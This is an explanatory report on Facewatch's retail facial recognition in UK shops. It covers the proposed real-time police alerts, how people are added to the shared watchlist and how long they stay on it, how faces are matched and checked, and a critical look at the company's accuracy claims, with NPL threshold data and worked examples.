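# Facewatch's police alerts: how UK shops' facial recognition is being connected to the police

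## What Facewatch announced and what has been launched

Facewatch is a British company that sells live facial recognition to shops. Cameras at the entrance film everyone who comes in, and software compares each face with a private list of people whom shops suspect of theft, violence or abuse. When a face matches, store staff get a message within seconds. On 30 June 2026 the company announced that the system would soon also alert the police whenever one of "the most serious offenders" walked in. A related product, Facewatch Live, compiles incident reports from shops and sends case files to police forces. It reportedly went into beta testing (a trial with real users before general release) in October. It is not publicly known whether any police officer has yet received a live alert from a Facewatch camera.

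Live facial recognition (LFR) means comparing the faces on a live camera feed with a list of wanted faces as people pass. The list is the watchlist. To make the comparison, software converts each face into a biometric template, a string of numbers computed from the image, and measures how close it lies to the templates of the people on the watchlist. If two templates are close enough, the software reports a match. The ICO, in *Balancing people’s privacy rights with the need to prevent crime*, described Facewatch's product in much the same way: it scans faces in real time as people enter a store and raises an alert for a "subject of interest". (The ICO is the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator.)

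Facewatch uses the term "subject of interest" for a person on its watchlist. People can be on the list without having been convicted of, or even charged with, a crime. In its publicity, the company prefers to call them "known offenders" and "repeat offenders", and most of the published figures about the system use those terms. An "alert" can be either a shop alert, which Facewatch has for years sent to store staff after a match, or a police alert, which would go to officers and only for people in the most serious category.

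Police forces have their own facial recognition, which a government guide, *Police use of facial recognition*, divides into live, retrospective and operator-initiated. Retrospective facial recognition, which every force in England and Wales uses, compares faces later, using stored images or footage. With operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer photographs someone and checks the picture on the spot. Facewatch's shop cameras use live facial recognition. Facewatch Live, despite its name, is a reporting platform that sends case files about incidents shops have already recorded.

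### From a wine bar to the high street

Simon Gordon, who ran Gordon's, the oldest wine bar in London, set up Facewatch in 2010 to protect businesses like his. About fifteen crimes happened at the bar every month, according to Harkness (2025) in the online magazine UnHerd. Pickpockets stole the wallets of two friends who were visiting him, and the police did not help with thefts that small.

Facewatch had no facial recognition at first. According to Professional Security's *What is Facewatch*, an early description of the service, a customer whose bag had been stolen could report the theft to staff, get a crime reference number straight away and cancel all their bank cards with one phone call, without going to a police station. The business got a log of its incidents and spent less time on each. By the time Facewatch started testing facial recognition, in December 2015, more than ten thousand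 businesses and thirteen police forces had registered with it, according to Biometric Update's *UK stores testing biometrics based ‘thief recognition’ solution*. Those businesses had signed up to share CCTV images and send footage to the authorities, so their number is a poor guide to how many shops have face-matching cameras today.

Facewatch was therefore connected with the police before it used facial recognition, and the company presents its 2026 platform as a return to its original purpose. But while a crime report from a wine bar in 2010 reached the police after a theft, a police alert would reach them as a person came through the door, before that person had done anything on that visit.

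A shop now buys access to a network as much as a camera system. Facewatch shares its database "by geography with every Facewatch subscriber", according to its product page *Real-Time Alerts*, so a report from one shop can trigger an alert in another. The company also acts as the data controller, the organisation legally responsible for deciding why and how personal data are used. Nick Fisher, its chief executive, promotes this as an advantage. He argues that a retailer that becomes its own data controller takes on serious legal liability and misses more than half of all alerts, because those come from incidents in other stores.

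### How many shops, and how many alerts

Press accounts of Facewatch's size differ widely because some count shops and others count retailers. The Next Web's *UK shops are about to get a four-second line to the police* put the system in "more than 100 UK shops". Asian Trader's *Privacy campaigners criticise Facewatch's real-time police alerts*, which covers the same July controversy, reports more than 100 *retailers*. The company's own figure, according to Salivio (2026) in *Facewatch launches crime platform with police alerts*, is more than 125 retailers operating thousands of stores. The Next Web seems to have mistaken retailers for individual shops. Sainsbury's alone had the system in 55 supermarkets at the time.

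Facewatch says it sends alerts to thousands of stores, but gives no exact number. The claim covers only shops that have the system, not every shop its customers operate, since a retailer with a thousand shops may install it in only a few. Facewatch's customers include Home Bargains, B&M, Spar, Budgens, Sports Direct and Flannels, along with garden centres and charity shops.

The alert totals are more precise. The table combines Facewatch's figures from two Asian Trader articles, *Live facial recognition triggered record 500,000 repeat offender alerts in 2025* and *Facewatch alerts retailers to nearly 300,000 repeat offender visits* (2026).

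| Period | Shop alerts | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 252,943 | 693 |
| 2025 | 516,739 | 1,415 |
| January to June 2026 | 297,433 | 1,643 |

The total number of alerts doubled between 2024 and 2025. Growth then slowed, with the daily rate in the first half of 2026 about 16% above the 2025 average, although June 2026 had the most alerts of any month on record, at 57,111. If "thousands of stores" means at least two thousand, each store averaged fewer than 30 alerts that month, or roughly one a day.

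These figures count visits that set off an alert, not people or thefts, so somebody on the watchlist who goes into the same shop every day for a week can produce seven alerts without stealing anything. Fisher himself has said that an alert "isn't a record of a crime that has already happened". His explanation of the growth has varied. In January he attributed the doubling partly to growth in repeat and organised offending. In the summer he said that alerts would naturally increase as more retailers adopted the technology, but still argued that they showed the same prolific offenders coming back. Without the number of participating stores in each year, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the growth is due to more offending rather than more cameras.

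The totals also do not show how often the system would alert the police, because Facewatch has not separated out the most serious category. If one in ten of the June alerts had qualified, police would have received about 190 a day across the country, compared with about two a day if one in a thousand had.

Among Facewatch's customers, Sainsbury's has the rollout that is easiest to follow. It began in September 2025 with an eight-week pilot in two shops, a superstore in Sydenham, south London, and a small branch at Oldfield Park in Bath, The Independent reported. Sainsbury's then announced five more London stores in *Purpose in action*: Dalston, Elephant and Castle, Ladbroke Grove, Camden and Whitechapel. By the start of July 2026 the system was live in 55 stores, and the chain planned to add up to 150 more before Christmas, according to Grocery Gazette's *Sainsbury's ramps up facial recognition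 rollout to tackle shoplifting* (2026). Biometric Update's headline, *Sainsbury's triples Facewatch facial recognition deployment across UK stores*, presents this expansion as complete when it was still a plan. It also understates the planned increase, which would bring the total to as many as 205 stores, nearly four times the July figure.

Sainsbury's has more than 1,400 shops, so 55 is about 4% of them and 205 would be about 15%. At the end of November, SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), a blog post on Facewatch, still described the extension from 55 stores to more than 200 as under way. The number in early December was probably between 55 and 205. At least one store, the East Dulwich branch, suspended Facewatch in August after a misidentification.

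Tesco, the largest British supermarket chain, has chosen a rival to Facewatch. It is to adopt the crime-reporting platform Auror, together with retrospective facial recognition across 3,000 stores, according to *Tesco to use non-live facial recognition in over 3,000 shops* (2026), published on 30 November by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch. That is far more stores than Sainsbury's has planned for Facewatch, but this facial recognition searches images after the event and does not warn staff as a person walks in.

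### The announcement of 30 June

In June, Facewatch announced a "Crime Management Platform", which it would launch in the autumn after testing it with existing retail partners. The platform would combine live facial recognition, incident reporting, case management and evidence for the police in one system, with the police alert as one feature. According to Asian Trader's *Facewatch to launch UK-first real-time police alert capability*, a match with a "high-risk offender" would trigger an instant notification so that officers could respond while an incident was still unfolding. Facewatch believed that nobody in the UK had done this before.

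Fisher said that once the system had matched one of "the worst offenders", a warning would go to the police "within an average of four seconds". As he worded it, that figure covers only the time between the match and the sending of the warning. Facewatch gave no figure for how long an officer would take to reach the shop.

The four seconds were also a forecast, for messages to police from a feature that Facewatch had yet to test with its retailers. The nine seconds that the company had reported in January were the average for its shop alerts in 2025, more than half a million messages to store staff, including those that its analysts had to check by eye. Biometric Update's *Facewatch retail facial recognition to notify police of repeat offender matches* compared the two figures and called the change a significant improvement. They may turn out to be comparable if Facewatch has sped up the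 whole process, but the announcement left that unclear.

It was vaguer still about whom the police would hear about. The descriptions included "the most serious offenders", "the worst offenders", and "the most prolific and dangerous repeat offenders". These are different groups. A man who steals meat twice a week is prolific, and a man who once threatened a cashier with a knife is dangerous, and a rule that sends officers after the first would produce many more alerts than a rule confined to the second. Facewatch published no definition with the announcement. (Its claim of 99.98% "operational accuracy", made in the same text, concerns the alerts that go to retailers and does not help with this question.)

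Facewatch also linked its police alerts to the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which had brought in new protections for shop workers and removed the £200 threshold below which the law treated shop theft as a lesser matter. The company said the alerts directly supported the intent of that change. Gordon had complained in 2010 that the police would not come out for small thefts. The Act went some way towards addressing that complaint, and Facewatch was now offering a way to call the police.

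The trade press covered the story within days, and it reached a general audience on 10 July, when the Guardian reported it. The Next Web wrote that the Guardian had "revealed" the feature, although Facewatch had been advertising it for ten days. The newspaper added objections from civil liberties groups. Charlie Whelton of Liberty, a human rights organisation, said that walking into a shop is not against the law, whatever a person has done before, and that calling the police on someone who might commit a crime "is really upending the way we do things". Sarah Lasoye of the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, called the speed at which a shopper could now encounter the police "a really dangerous escalation".

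Whelton also called the technology "untested", which was accurate for the police alert in July, according to the company's own timetable. His main objection would apply even to a system that never mistook one face for another, because a correct match shows only that a person on the list has come in. Facewatch answers that a small number of people commit most retail crime and that some of them carry weapons, so warnings are useful when they come before anything happens. The two sides disagree about whether a past allegation is reason enough to call the police.

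Accounts differ on whether a person decides to alert the police. In Facewatch's June announcement, the match itself triggers the notification. Asian Trader, reporting the July criticism, described a feature that would "allow retailers to send real-time alerts to police", which suggests that someone in the shop or at head office decides. That would be a considerable safeguard, but Facewatch's own description does not mention it.

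### What has been running since October

Facewatch began live beta testing of Facewatch Live on 23 October 2026, according to the blog SmarterArticles. The free platform assembles incident reports, CCTV footage and witness statements into case files and submits them to participating police forces. Facewatch declined to say which forces are accepting the files, or how many. The October date is less certain than the June one because the blog draws on other people's reporting, but it fits the company's promised autumn launch and the coverage that followed.

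That coverage came mostly in the second half of November. Woodhams (2026), in *‘Cowboy policing’* on the technology site TechRadar, reported on 20 November that campaigners thought the new platform "ripe for wrongful privacy intrusion". Three days later Big Brother Watch published the full statement in *Surveillance firm Facewatch can send your photo directly to police* (2026), describing Facewatch as "rolling out" the software. "Rolling out" sounds further along than "beta testing", but the distinction hardly matters to someone whose photograph is in one of the case files, because the police have it either way.

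Facewatch Live looks like the reporting half of the Crime Management Platform under a new name, since its functions and launch season match those announced. Evidence that the police alert has launched is harder to find. SmarterArticles writes that the June promise has become "a pilot with no published map of who receives the alerts", which reads as though alerts were already going out. But the post then describes the case files, and gives no example of an alert reaching a police force and no measured response time.

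Big Brother Watch's objections are consistent with this. Silkie Carlo, the group's director, warned in November of police "rifling through thousands of retailer photos to match grainy CCTV images", and of pictures arriving with little context or oversight. Both concerns are about officers searching stored material after an incident, whereas in July the campaigners were worried about officers turning up while someone was shopping.

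There is reasonable evidence that the reporting platform is in use, at least as a trial, but no public evidence that the four-second alert works. The alert needs a police force that has agreed to receive it, and Facewatch has not named one. It also needs control room staff who know how to respond. The feature may be running in a closed trial, or it may not yet exist outside the company's own tests.

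## How a person is put on the watchlist

Every alert, whether to a shop or to the police, depends on an existing watchlist entry, and most entries come from shop staff. The rules for making one are in Facewatch's privacy notice, *Our Commitment to Personal Privacy*, described here as it stood in April 2025. Facewatch may have revised it since, partly because of the new platform. Big Brother Watch described an older set of rules, looser in places, in a July 2022 complaint to the ICO about Facewatch and Southern Co-op, a supermarket chain that was then a Facewatch customer. Several details in the complaint no longer hold.

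### From an incident to a report

If a guard sees someone leave without paying, the guard or a colleague authorised to use the system can write an incident report and attach a picture, which can come from the camera at the door. Facewatch keeps images of everyone who walks in for up to seven days, including people who match nobody on the watchlist, so that staff can go back and pick out a face. Facewatch says it deletes the biometric template of a non-matching face at once, which would leave only an ordinary photograph. According to SmarterArticles, Fisher said in 2022 that the company kept images for five days, so it seems to have lengthened the period.

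The report must include a formal witness statement showing that an offence took place and that there are reasonable grounds to suspect the person in the picture. At the time of the 2022 complaint, a watchlist entry held the date of the offence, a photograph, a short summary of what happened, and the person's name if the shop knew it. The software searches for faces, so it works just as well without a name, but Facewatch cannot write to someone it knows only from a photograph.

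In 2022, the user guide also allowed shops to report incidents from the previous two years, according to SmarterArticles' summary of the complaint. A shop reporting a theft from the year before would have needed a picture saved from its own CCTV, since the images from the door would no longer have been available.

Police forces that had a formal agreement with Facewatch could also add people to the list, and the company took further material from police websites and the charity Crimestoppers. The April 2025 notice defines subjects of interest as people whom "business subscribers" have uploaded, which does not obviously cover people added by the police. Either Facewatch no longer accepts police entries or the definition is incomplete.

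### The standard of evidence

A shop needs a reasonable suspicion that the person has carried out an unlawful act, but not a conviction, a charge or even a report to the police. Facewatch accepts evidence from a "personal witness or CCTV", so a guard's word can be enough without footage.

Reasonable suspicion is also the standard police in England and Wales must meet to arrest someone, and it is well below the "more likely than not" that a civil court requires. But after an arrest, other people test the suspicion. The suspect gives an account, a custody officer and perhaps a prosecutor look at the evidence, and the case may go to court. The suspicion that puts someone on the watchlist is usually not tested further. The witness typically works for the business that lost the goods, and nothing in the notice requires anyone to ask the accused person for their side.

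I think the low standard is reasonable for a shop that wants to keep somebody out of its own premises. Shops have long barred people on suspicion, and most shop thefts never lead to a charge, so a list of convicted thieves would omit most of the people staff deal with.

 It is a weaker argument for keeping them out of other companies' shops, and weaker again for calling the police.

### What conduct counts

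In 2022 Facewatch listed people for "crime or disorder". According to SmarterArticles, the categories in the complaint included verbal abuse, "urban explorer" (someone who enters closed or abandoned buildings to look around) and "other". An earlier policy also let shops list people for anti-social behaviour such as begging, street drinking and vagrancy, according to Big Brother Watch's *Shops' use of live facial recognition* (2024). Begging was still an offence under the Vagrancy Act 1824, so the group overstates its case when it says these are clearly not criminal offences. It argued more broadly that the list served to keep out unwelcome people as well as thieves, citing a since-deleted video in which a Facewatch product manager talked about discouraging "undesirables".

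The April 2025 notice is narrower and defines subjects of interest by "unlawful acts". But its passage on the seven-day images refers to people suspected of "crime or disorder". That wording may be left over from the old rules, or disorder may still make someone a subject of interest.

It is less clear how serious the act must be. Bonner (2023), writing as the ICO's deputy commissioner at the end of its investigation, said that Facewatch was reducing the data it collected by "focusing on repeat offenders or individuals committing significant offences". Big Brother Watch reads the outcome as a rule that shops may list only serious or repeat offenders, but Bonner's softer wording describes an improvement Facewatch was making. The exact commitment is not public. The ICO (2023) blacked out the list of agreed changes when it released its closing letter to the company, and the letter covers both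 steps Facewatch had completed and steps it had yet to take.

Despite Facewatch's promises, its April 2025 notice sets no minimum value for a theft and requires no second offence. Boffey (2025) reports in *Shopper put on facial recognition list after row over 39p tablets* that a London woman found she was on the list after a dispute over 39p worth of paracetamol at a Home Bargains in Chadwell Heath. Big Brother Watch (2026) cites an entry over less than £1 of paracetamol, probably the same case, and had earlier reported accusations involving goods worth only £1. These few cases cannot show what a typical entry looks like, but they do show that a focus on significant or repeated offending did not keep every trivial accusation off the list.

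### Facewatch's review and the Fyfe allegation

Before adding someone to the watchlist, Facewatch reviews the shop's report to see whether it shows both an offence and reasonable grounds for suspecting that person. The reviewer has to judge an accusation, unlike the analyst who later checks a match by comparing two faces.

The reviewer works mainly from what the shop has sent. That should be enough to reject a report that has no witness statement or that describes rude but lawful behaviour, but it is much less useful for detecting a mistaken or dishonest witness. If a guard writes that a man hid a packet of steak under his coat and attaches a picture of the man walking in, the picture fits the story whether or not he took anything.

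Paul Fyfe, a former security guard, has alleged that people were maliciously added to the watchlist 10 to 15 times. Nick Fisher denies this and points to the company's safeguards. In 2022 he told Biometric Update that uploaded images came with "a complete evidence trail". The written safeguards also include the witness statement, the review of every incident, and a warning that anyone who uploads non-compliant data could face fines or censure from the ICO. According to Facewatch's compliance page, staff must also accept terms of use and complete training when they register.

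These measures would deter some false reports and record who made them, but would not necessarily expose a false report. Requiring footage of the offence would make a malicious entry much harder, but Facewatch accepts a witness instead. Fyfe's allegation is one man's account, and 10 to 15 entries would be a tiny share of a national list. The denial is equally hard to check from outside. Counts of the reports that reviewers reject and the entries that Facewatch later withdraws would help show how well the review works.

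Responsibility for a false entry is more complicated than Facewatch's claim to be the sole data controller, reported by Asian Trader, suggests. On its undated compliance page, Facewatch tells customers that they are data controllers when they enter and use their own data, while Facewatch is the controller for its services. On that account, the shop is responsible for what its guard wrote, and Facewatch for what happened to the report afterwards.

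### Children, older people and vulnerable people

Facewatch chooses not to list people under 18 or aged 80 and over, or to send alerts about them, unless their recorded actions threaten somebody's safety. It applies this rule using software that estimates age from a face. A 17-year-old whom the software estimates to be 20 could therefore be listed, while a young-looking adult might be left off.

The exception covers people who are a threat "to the safety of others or themselves". Read literally, it would allow a shop to list a distressed teenager who was a danger only to themselves.

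Bonner also wrote that Facewatch was protecting people "classified as vulnerable" by making sure that they did not become subjects of interest, but the April 2025 notice contains only the age limits, with no general rule on vulnerability and no explanation of who would classify people as vulnerable. A guard who catches a stranger shoplifting is unlikely to know whether that person has a mental illness, an addiction or a learning disability. Big Brother Watch argues that young people and people with mental health problems remain particularly at risk of being listed.

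### How an entry reaches other shops

Once Facewatch accepts a report, it adds the person's biometric template to what the ICO called a "shared national facial recognition watchlist". Facewatch then selects which people on that list will trigger alerts at each shop, so the guard who files a report does not choose which other shops will act on it. Facewatch tells its customers that they need not worry about "taking the sharing decision".

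In 2022 Facewatch shared an entry with subscribing shops within 8 miles in London and up to 46 miles in very rural areas, and used algorithms to estimate where the person was most likely to offend. An 8-mile radius covers about 200 square miles, a third of Greater London, while a 46-mile radius covers about 6,600, more than four-fifths of the area of Wales. The larger area may contain fewer shops, but a person living there may have few other shops to use.

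In its April 2025 notice, Facewatch gives no distances but says it limits alerts to "a defined area relevant to the subscriber and the crime committed", which suggests that an entry for violence could be shared over a wider area than one for theft. In June 2026 it spoke of sharing alerts "proportionately" with "all retail partners across its network". This could mean that every retailer takes part in local sharing, or that some entries are now shared nationwide.

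Staff in the other shops see nothing until the person walks in. The alert shows them the facial images, the date, the percentage similarity, the type of offence and any warning marker, such as one for violence. They can open the full incident report only if their own business uploaded it. Facewatch promised customers ["full access to our complete database"](#) of persons of interest on a web page from July 2024, so the company has either tightened the rule since then or described it loosely to sell the product.

 

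The restriction protects people on the list from shop staff looking through it out of curiosity. It also means that the guard who gets an alert can't judge the original accusation. He can check whether the face matches, but all he knows about the accusation is a label such as "theft".

Fisher says more than half of all alerts come from incidents in other stores. If so, roughly 150,000 of the alerts in the first half of 2026 relied on another store's report. According to Big Brother Watch, Danielle Horan's entry was shared with other shops in her area.

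### How long an entry lasts

Facewatch keeps an entry for up to 12 months from the person's last recorded incident. If an incident involved a weapon, an assault causing bodily harm or a threat of either, the period is two years. Facewatch can keep data for longer if it expects legal proceedings. The company once kept all repeat offenders' images for two years, but Fisher said in 2022 that it had cut this to one.

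Facewatch counts a person's time on the watchlist from their last incident, so each new report restarts the count. Someone whom shops report every eleven months would never come off the list.

A person can also come off the watchlist early. Facewatch removes the record of an incident if there is a finding of no crime, a not guilty verdict or an end to proceedings, but it keeps the records of any other incidents. This protects people whose cases reach the police or a court. It does little for somebody whom a shop never reported to the police, because no officer will examine the case and find that there was no crime. That person has to learn that the entry exists and then ask Facewatch to correct or erase it.

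### Whether the person finds out

Facewatch does not promise in its privacy notice to tell people when it adds them to the watchlist. It relies on signs at the shop entrance and the notice itself to tell customers that facial recognition is in use, but not whether they are on the watchlist. The woman in Boffey's report found out she was on it when an employee asked her to leave and pointed to a Facewatch sign.

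A person can find out what they are accused of by making a subject access request, a legal demand to see the data an organisation holds about them. Big Brother Watch's guide for people in this position, *Facial recognition support*, says this is often the only way. Facewatch asks for proof of identity, which it says it deletes after checking, so someone the company knew only by their face may have to give it their name and documents.

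The April 2025 notice gives two periods for keeping alert records, 48 hours in one passage and seven days in another. An organisation normally has a month to answer a subject access request. The watchlist entry should still exist by then, but the record of the alert that led to the confrontation may already have been deleted.

### One report, followed through

In a hypothetical case, a discount shop in Lewisham, south-east London, reports a woman to Facewatch for taking a £6 lipstick on 1 December 2026. The shop's guard finds her face among the week's images, writes a statement and selects "theft". Facewatch's reviewer sees that the report includes an offence and a witness, and accepts it without anyone contacting the woman or the police.

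Suppose Facewatch still uses the 8-mile radius from 2022, so subscribing shops in Stratford and Croydon are both within range. On 12 December she walks into one in Stratford for the first time, and the guard gets an alert with her picture and the word "theft". He may watch her, ask her to leave or do nothing, depending on the shop's policy. If she went there once a week for the rest of the year, the Lewisham report could produce about 50 alerts in that shop alone.

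With no further incident, the entry would expire by 1 December 2027. But if the Stratford guard stopped her in November 2027 and she lost her temper and shoved him, his report of an assault would extend her time on the list by at least another year. The first report would have caused the encounter that led to the second.

If the Lewisham guard had also written in his statement that she threatened to injure him, the retention period would double to two years. The alert in Stratford might carry a warning for violence, and the guard there would probably approach her differently. Every one of these steps would follow even if she had paid for the lipstick and threatened nobody.

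### Who counts as one of the "most serious"

Facewatch has not explained how a person enters the category that triggers a police alert. The closest thing to a published definition is its retention rule for weapons, bodily harm and threats of either, the only place in the April 2025 notice where Facewatch sorts subjects of interest by how serious their alleged conduct is. Facewatch could conveniently base police alerts on this rule, since it already has to record those incidents separately in order to keep them for longer. There is no evidence that it does so, and the rule would miss prolific thieves who never threaten anyone, whom the June announcement also seemed to cover.

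It is also not known who decides whether a person goes on the watchlist. Shop staff could in effect decide by selecting the offence type. A Facewatch reviewer could judge each case separately, software could count incidents, or a police force could set the criteria and approve each name. Who decides affects how easily a mistake gets through. If the offence type alone determines this, one guard's description could send officers to a shop miles away, whereas a force that approved each name could compare the accusation with its own records.

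Facewatch described the police alert feature as applying to matches at a "participating store", according to Biometric Update. Retailers may therefore be able to opt in or out, so the same person could set off a police alert in one shop and only a shop alert next door.

Facewatch has not disclosed how many people are in the category, whether a single incident is enough to put someone in it, how long they stay in it or whether they can appeal. It has also not said that the category requires stronger evidence than the rest of the watchlist. If reasonable suspicion is enough for this category too, the police could first learn of an accusation from an alert that the accused person has just walked into a shop. The April 2025 notice does not list the police among the recipients of personal data, so Facewatch would need to update it before sending alerts.

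## How a face is matched and checked

The woman whom the Lewisham shop reported walks into the Stratford shop from the earlier example, followed by a man who is not on the watchlist. The door camera films both, and Facewatch's system treats them alike at first.

### From the camera to the alert

Face detection software looks for faces in the video and crops them out. Facewatch encrypts the images and sends them to a cloud server, where other software computes a biometric template from each face. In 2020 a small computer in the shop computed the templates, according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch, Vista CCTV deliver GDPR-compliant biometric surveillance solution for retail, hospitality*. The software compares each template with those on the watchlist, gives each comparison a score, and reports a match if the score reaches a preset threshold.

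The man's scores all fall short, so Facewatch's rules require it to delete his template immediately but let it keep his photograph for up to a week. Software could compute the template again from the photograph, so deleting the template mainly protects him from being tracked automatically between shops. In 2020 Facewatch's Nick Fisher promised faster deletion, telling Biometric Update that the system deleted an unmatched image in 0.3 seconds, although he may have meant the template.

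One of the woman's scores is high enough, so her image goes to a second algorithm. This is Amazon's facial recognition software, which Facewatch says retains nothing about the picture. At least in 2023, the first algorithm was SAFR, made by the American company RealNetworks. Facewatch named SAFR as its primary algorithm that year.

It is less clear whether a person at Facewatch looks at her face before the shop gets the alert. Facewatch says in its April 2025 privacy notice that it sends an alert only if the similarity is at least 99% "or a Facewatch facial analyst considers there is a match", so a high-scoring match could go straight to the shop. But later in the notice it says a trained employee checks all alerts. Its other statements differ in the same way. In January 2026 it described analysts stepping in when a match "requires human intervention", as Asian Trader reported, while in June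 it described a human verification stage before any alert went out. Facewatch may have tightened the procedure between those dates, or the June version may be a simplification.

The 99% is also easy to misread. It measures how alike two pictures are, not how likely they are to show the same person, so identical twins could score that highly. CSIS, an American think tank, warns in *How Does Facial Recognition Work?* that people can misunderstand such scores. Facewatch makes the mistake more likely by describing the number it shows to shop staff as "the percentage of certainty that the images are a match".

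Facewatch recruits "super recognisers", people with an unusual talent for faces, as analysts, and says this ensures "always human intervention". Their check should catch obvious errors, such as a match between people of very different ages, but it is less reliable for close lookalikes. A research blog from the University of Reading notes that people make far more mistakes than software in the same kinds of face-matching task. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* adds that software tends to fail on difficult cases, where a human reviewer may be unable to correct it. Super recognisers are better than most people at matching faces, but Facewatch has not published how often they overrule the software or how often they are wrong.

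The guard in the shop makes the last check. He sees the woman as well as the alert, so he has information the analyst lacks, such as her height and build. If he decides she is someone else, he can click "no match" to remove the alert from his screen. If he ignores the alert, it disappears within an hour.

### Nine seconds and four seconds

In 2025, shop alerts went out an average of nine seconds after the software found a match, including alerts that waited for an analyst. If analysts checked only some alerts, that average combines automatic alerts with slower, checked ones. For example, the average would be nine seconds if half the alerts went out automatically after two seconds and the other half took sixteen.

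The four seconds for police alerts may not be comparable with the nine seconds for shop alerts, because the timing may start from a different point. Fisher spoke of warning police "the moment the worst offenders are matched and flagged on our network", but it is unclear what he meant by "flagged". If he meant that the software has found a match, the police would get their message in less than half the time a shop now waits. If he meant that an analyst has approved the match, the four seconds would cover little more than sending the message. The police might then be alerted about 13 seconds after the match, assuming shop alerts still take nine.

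The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), part of the official guidance for police forces, defines "recognition time" more clearly, as the average time between a listed person passing the camera and the system generating an alert. It excludes the time an operator needs to assess the match. Facewatch has not published a figure using this definition.

A human check could fit into four seconds if an analyst is free and the faces are plainly the same. SAFR's *Superior Performance*, a marketing page, advertises matching in under a tenth of a second, which leaves perhaps three seconds for the pictures to reach the analyst, for the analyst to compare them and click, and for the message to go out. The number of alerts would not prevent this, since 1,643 a day over 14 hours of trading is about two a minute, though analysts would also see matches they reject. But an average of four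 seconds leaves almost no time to consider doubtful faces, which are the main reason for having the check.

The extra speed would not help the police much. A guard may need a warning within seconds, because a customer can walk about 12 metres in nine seconds, but officers will usually take minutes to arrive. Facewatch could therefore spend an extra half-minute on each police alert with little disadvantage.

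### What the threshold changes

Facial recognition software can report a false match or miss someone who is on the watchlist. Raising the match threshold reduces false matches but increases misses.

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, measured this trade-off for software from the company Corsight in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). NPL used footage from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022, during which 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) walked past the cameras about ten times each among the ordinary crowd. NPL ran the footage through the software twice. In the first run, the volunteers' photographs were on a watchlist with about 180,000 police custody images, so NPL could count how often the software recognised them. For the second run, NPL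 removed the volunteers' photographs, so any match with a volunteer had to be false.

| Threshold | Passes by listed people correctly matched | Passes by unlisted people falsely matched | Expected false matches with 18,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0.00% | fewer than 1 in 20,000 |

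Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 cut false matches from 48 to two, but the system missed about seven more listed people in every hundred passes. That looks like a good trade-off for a shop, where a miss may mean losing some stock and a false match may lead to an innocent customer being accused. The case for a high threshold is even stronger if the alert goes to the police.

The last column of the table shows how the watchlist's length affects false matches. An unlisted visitor is about ten times as likely to resemble somebody on a list of 18,000 as on a list of 1,800. For the shorter list, NPL expected one false match in 57,000 passes at a threshold of 55. Sharing entries locally, as Facewatch does, therefore helps accuracy as well as privacy. If the company shared more entries nationwide, each shop would get more false matches unless it also raised its threshold.

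A threshold is meaningful only for the software it belongs to. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, Essex Police said it would set its system "at 0.6 or above" to treat demographic groups fairly, but Big Brother Watch found that the number came from tests of a different company's algorithm. So looking up Facewatch's 99% in NPL's table doesn't give Facewatch's error rate. Facewatch has not published its miss rate or the size of its watchlist.

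### What 99.98% accuracy could mean

Facewatch says its process delivers "99.98% operational accuracy", but no independent body has published a test that supports the figure. Biometric Update's *Facewatch appoints leading privacy barrister as UK retail facial recognition expands* reports that one of the UK's four largest supermarket chains has tested the system. It also reports concern about the lack of an independent audit. In July, Biometric Update attributed the 99.98% figure to Charlie Whelton of Liberty, apparently by mistake, which made it look as if one of Facewatch's critics had vouched for it.

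"Operational accuracy" has no standard definition. Facewatch uses the phrase when describing how it checks alerts, so its 99.98% figure most naturally means the share of alerts that show the right person. If so, about 103 of the 516,739 shop alerts in 2025 were wrong, or about two a week. The cases that Retail Gazette's *Shoppers wrongly accused of theft by facial recognition systems* (2026) describes would then be compatible with the claim, since some misidentifications would be expected.

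Even this version is hard to verify, because Facewatch can count only the errors that somebody notices. A guard may click "no match", or an analyst may spot a mistake when reviewing alerts, which Facewatch keeps for seven days. But the analyst compares the same kinds of picture as before, so a lookalike who passed the first check may well pass the second. A shopper who is wrongly asked to leave might go home without reporting the mistake. The true number of wrong alerts could therefore be higher than the number Facewatch records.

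On this reading, the 99.98% figure also leaves out the listed people the system misses. Facewatch could make its alerts more accurate by raising the threshold until the system caught only half of the listed people who came in, and the figure would not show the people missed. The ICO expects organisations to be able to record both kinds of error where appropriate, according to the checklist in *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) and surveillance*.

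The 99.98% figure also doesn't cover false accusations on the watchlist or mistakes by shop staff. The software can correctly match a woman who was wrongly accused of stealing lipstick. Sainsbury's told Asian Trader that staff at Elephant and Castle had approached the wrong person after a correct alert, and cited the 99.98% figure in the system's defence. It gave a similar explanation for the East Dulwich case in August, according to Retail Customer Experience's *UK supermarket pauses facial recognition system after customer wrongly accused* (2026).

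Facewatch's earlier accuracy figures are another reason for caution. In 2023 the company claimed 99.87% accuracy "in live conditions". SAFR's maker advertises the same percentage for its algorithm, and Dan Grimm, a RealNetworks vice-president, had already quoted it in an article about tests from 2019. This may be a coincidence, but it seems more likely that Facewatch presented its supplier's figure as the performance of its own system in shops. Facewatch later claimed 99.97% and now claims 99.98%. If all three numbers measured the same thing, errors would have fallen from 13 in 10,000 to two, but Facewatch has not explained how it calculated any of them.

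### A worked example with assumed figures

Most people who walk into a shop are not on the watchlist, so false matches can make up a large share of all matches even if the software rarely makes them. The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measurements from Facewatch. Suppose that cameras film 1,000,000 faces, of which 1,000 belong to people on the watchlist, and that the software matches 90% of those 1,000 and falsely matches one in 10,000 of the rest.

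| | On the watchlist | Not on the watchlist |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 900 | about 100 |
| Not matched | 100 | about 998,900 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |

The software wrongly matches only one in 10,000 visitors who are not on the watchlist, yet one in ten of its matches is wrong before human review. At the College of Policing's suggested ceiling of one false alert per 1,000 people, there would be 999 false matches for every 900 true ones, so more than half would be wrong.

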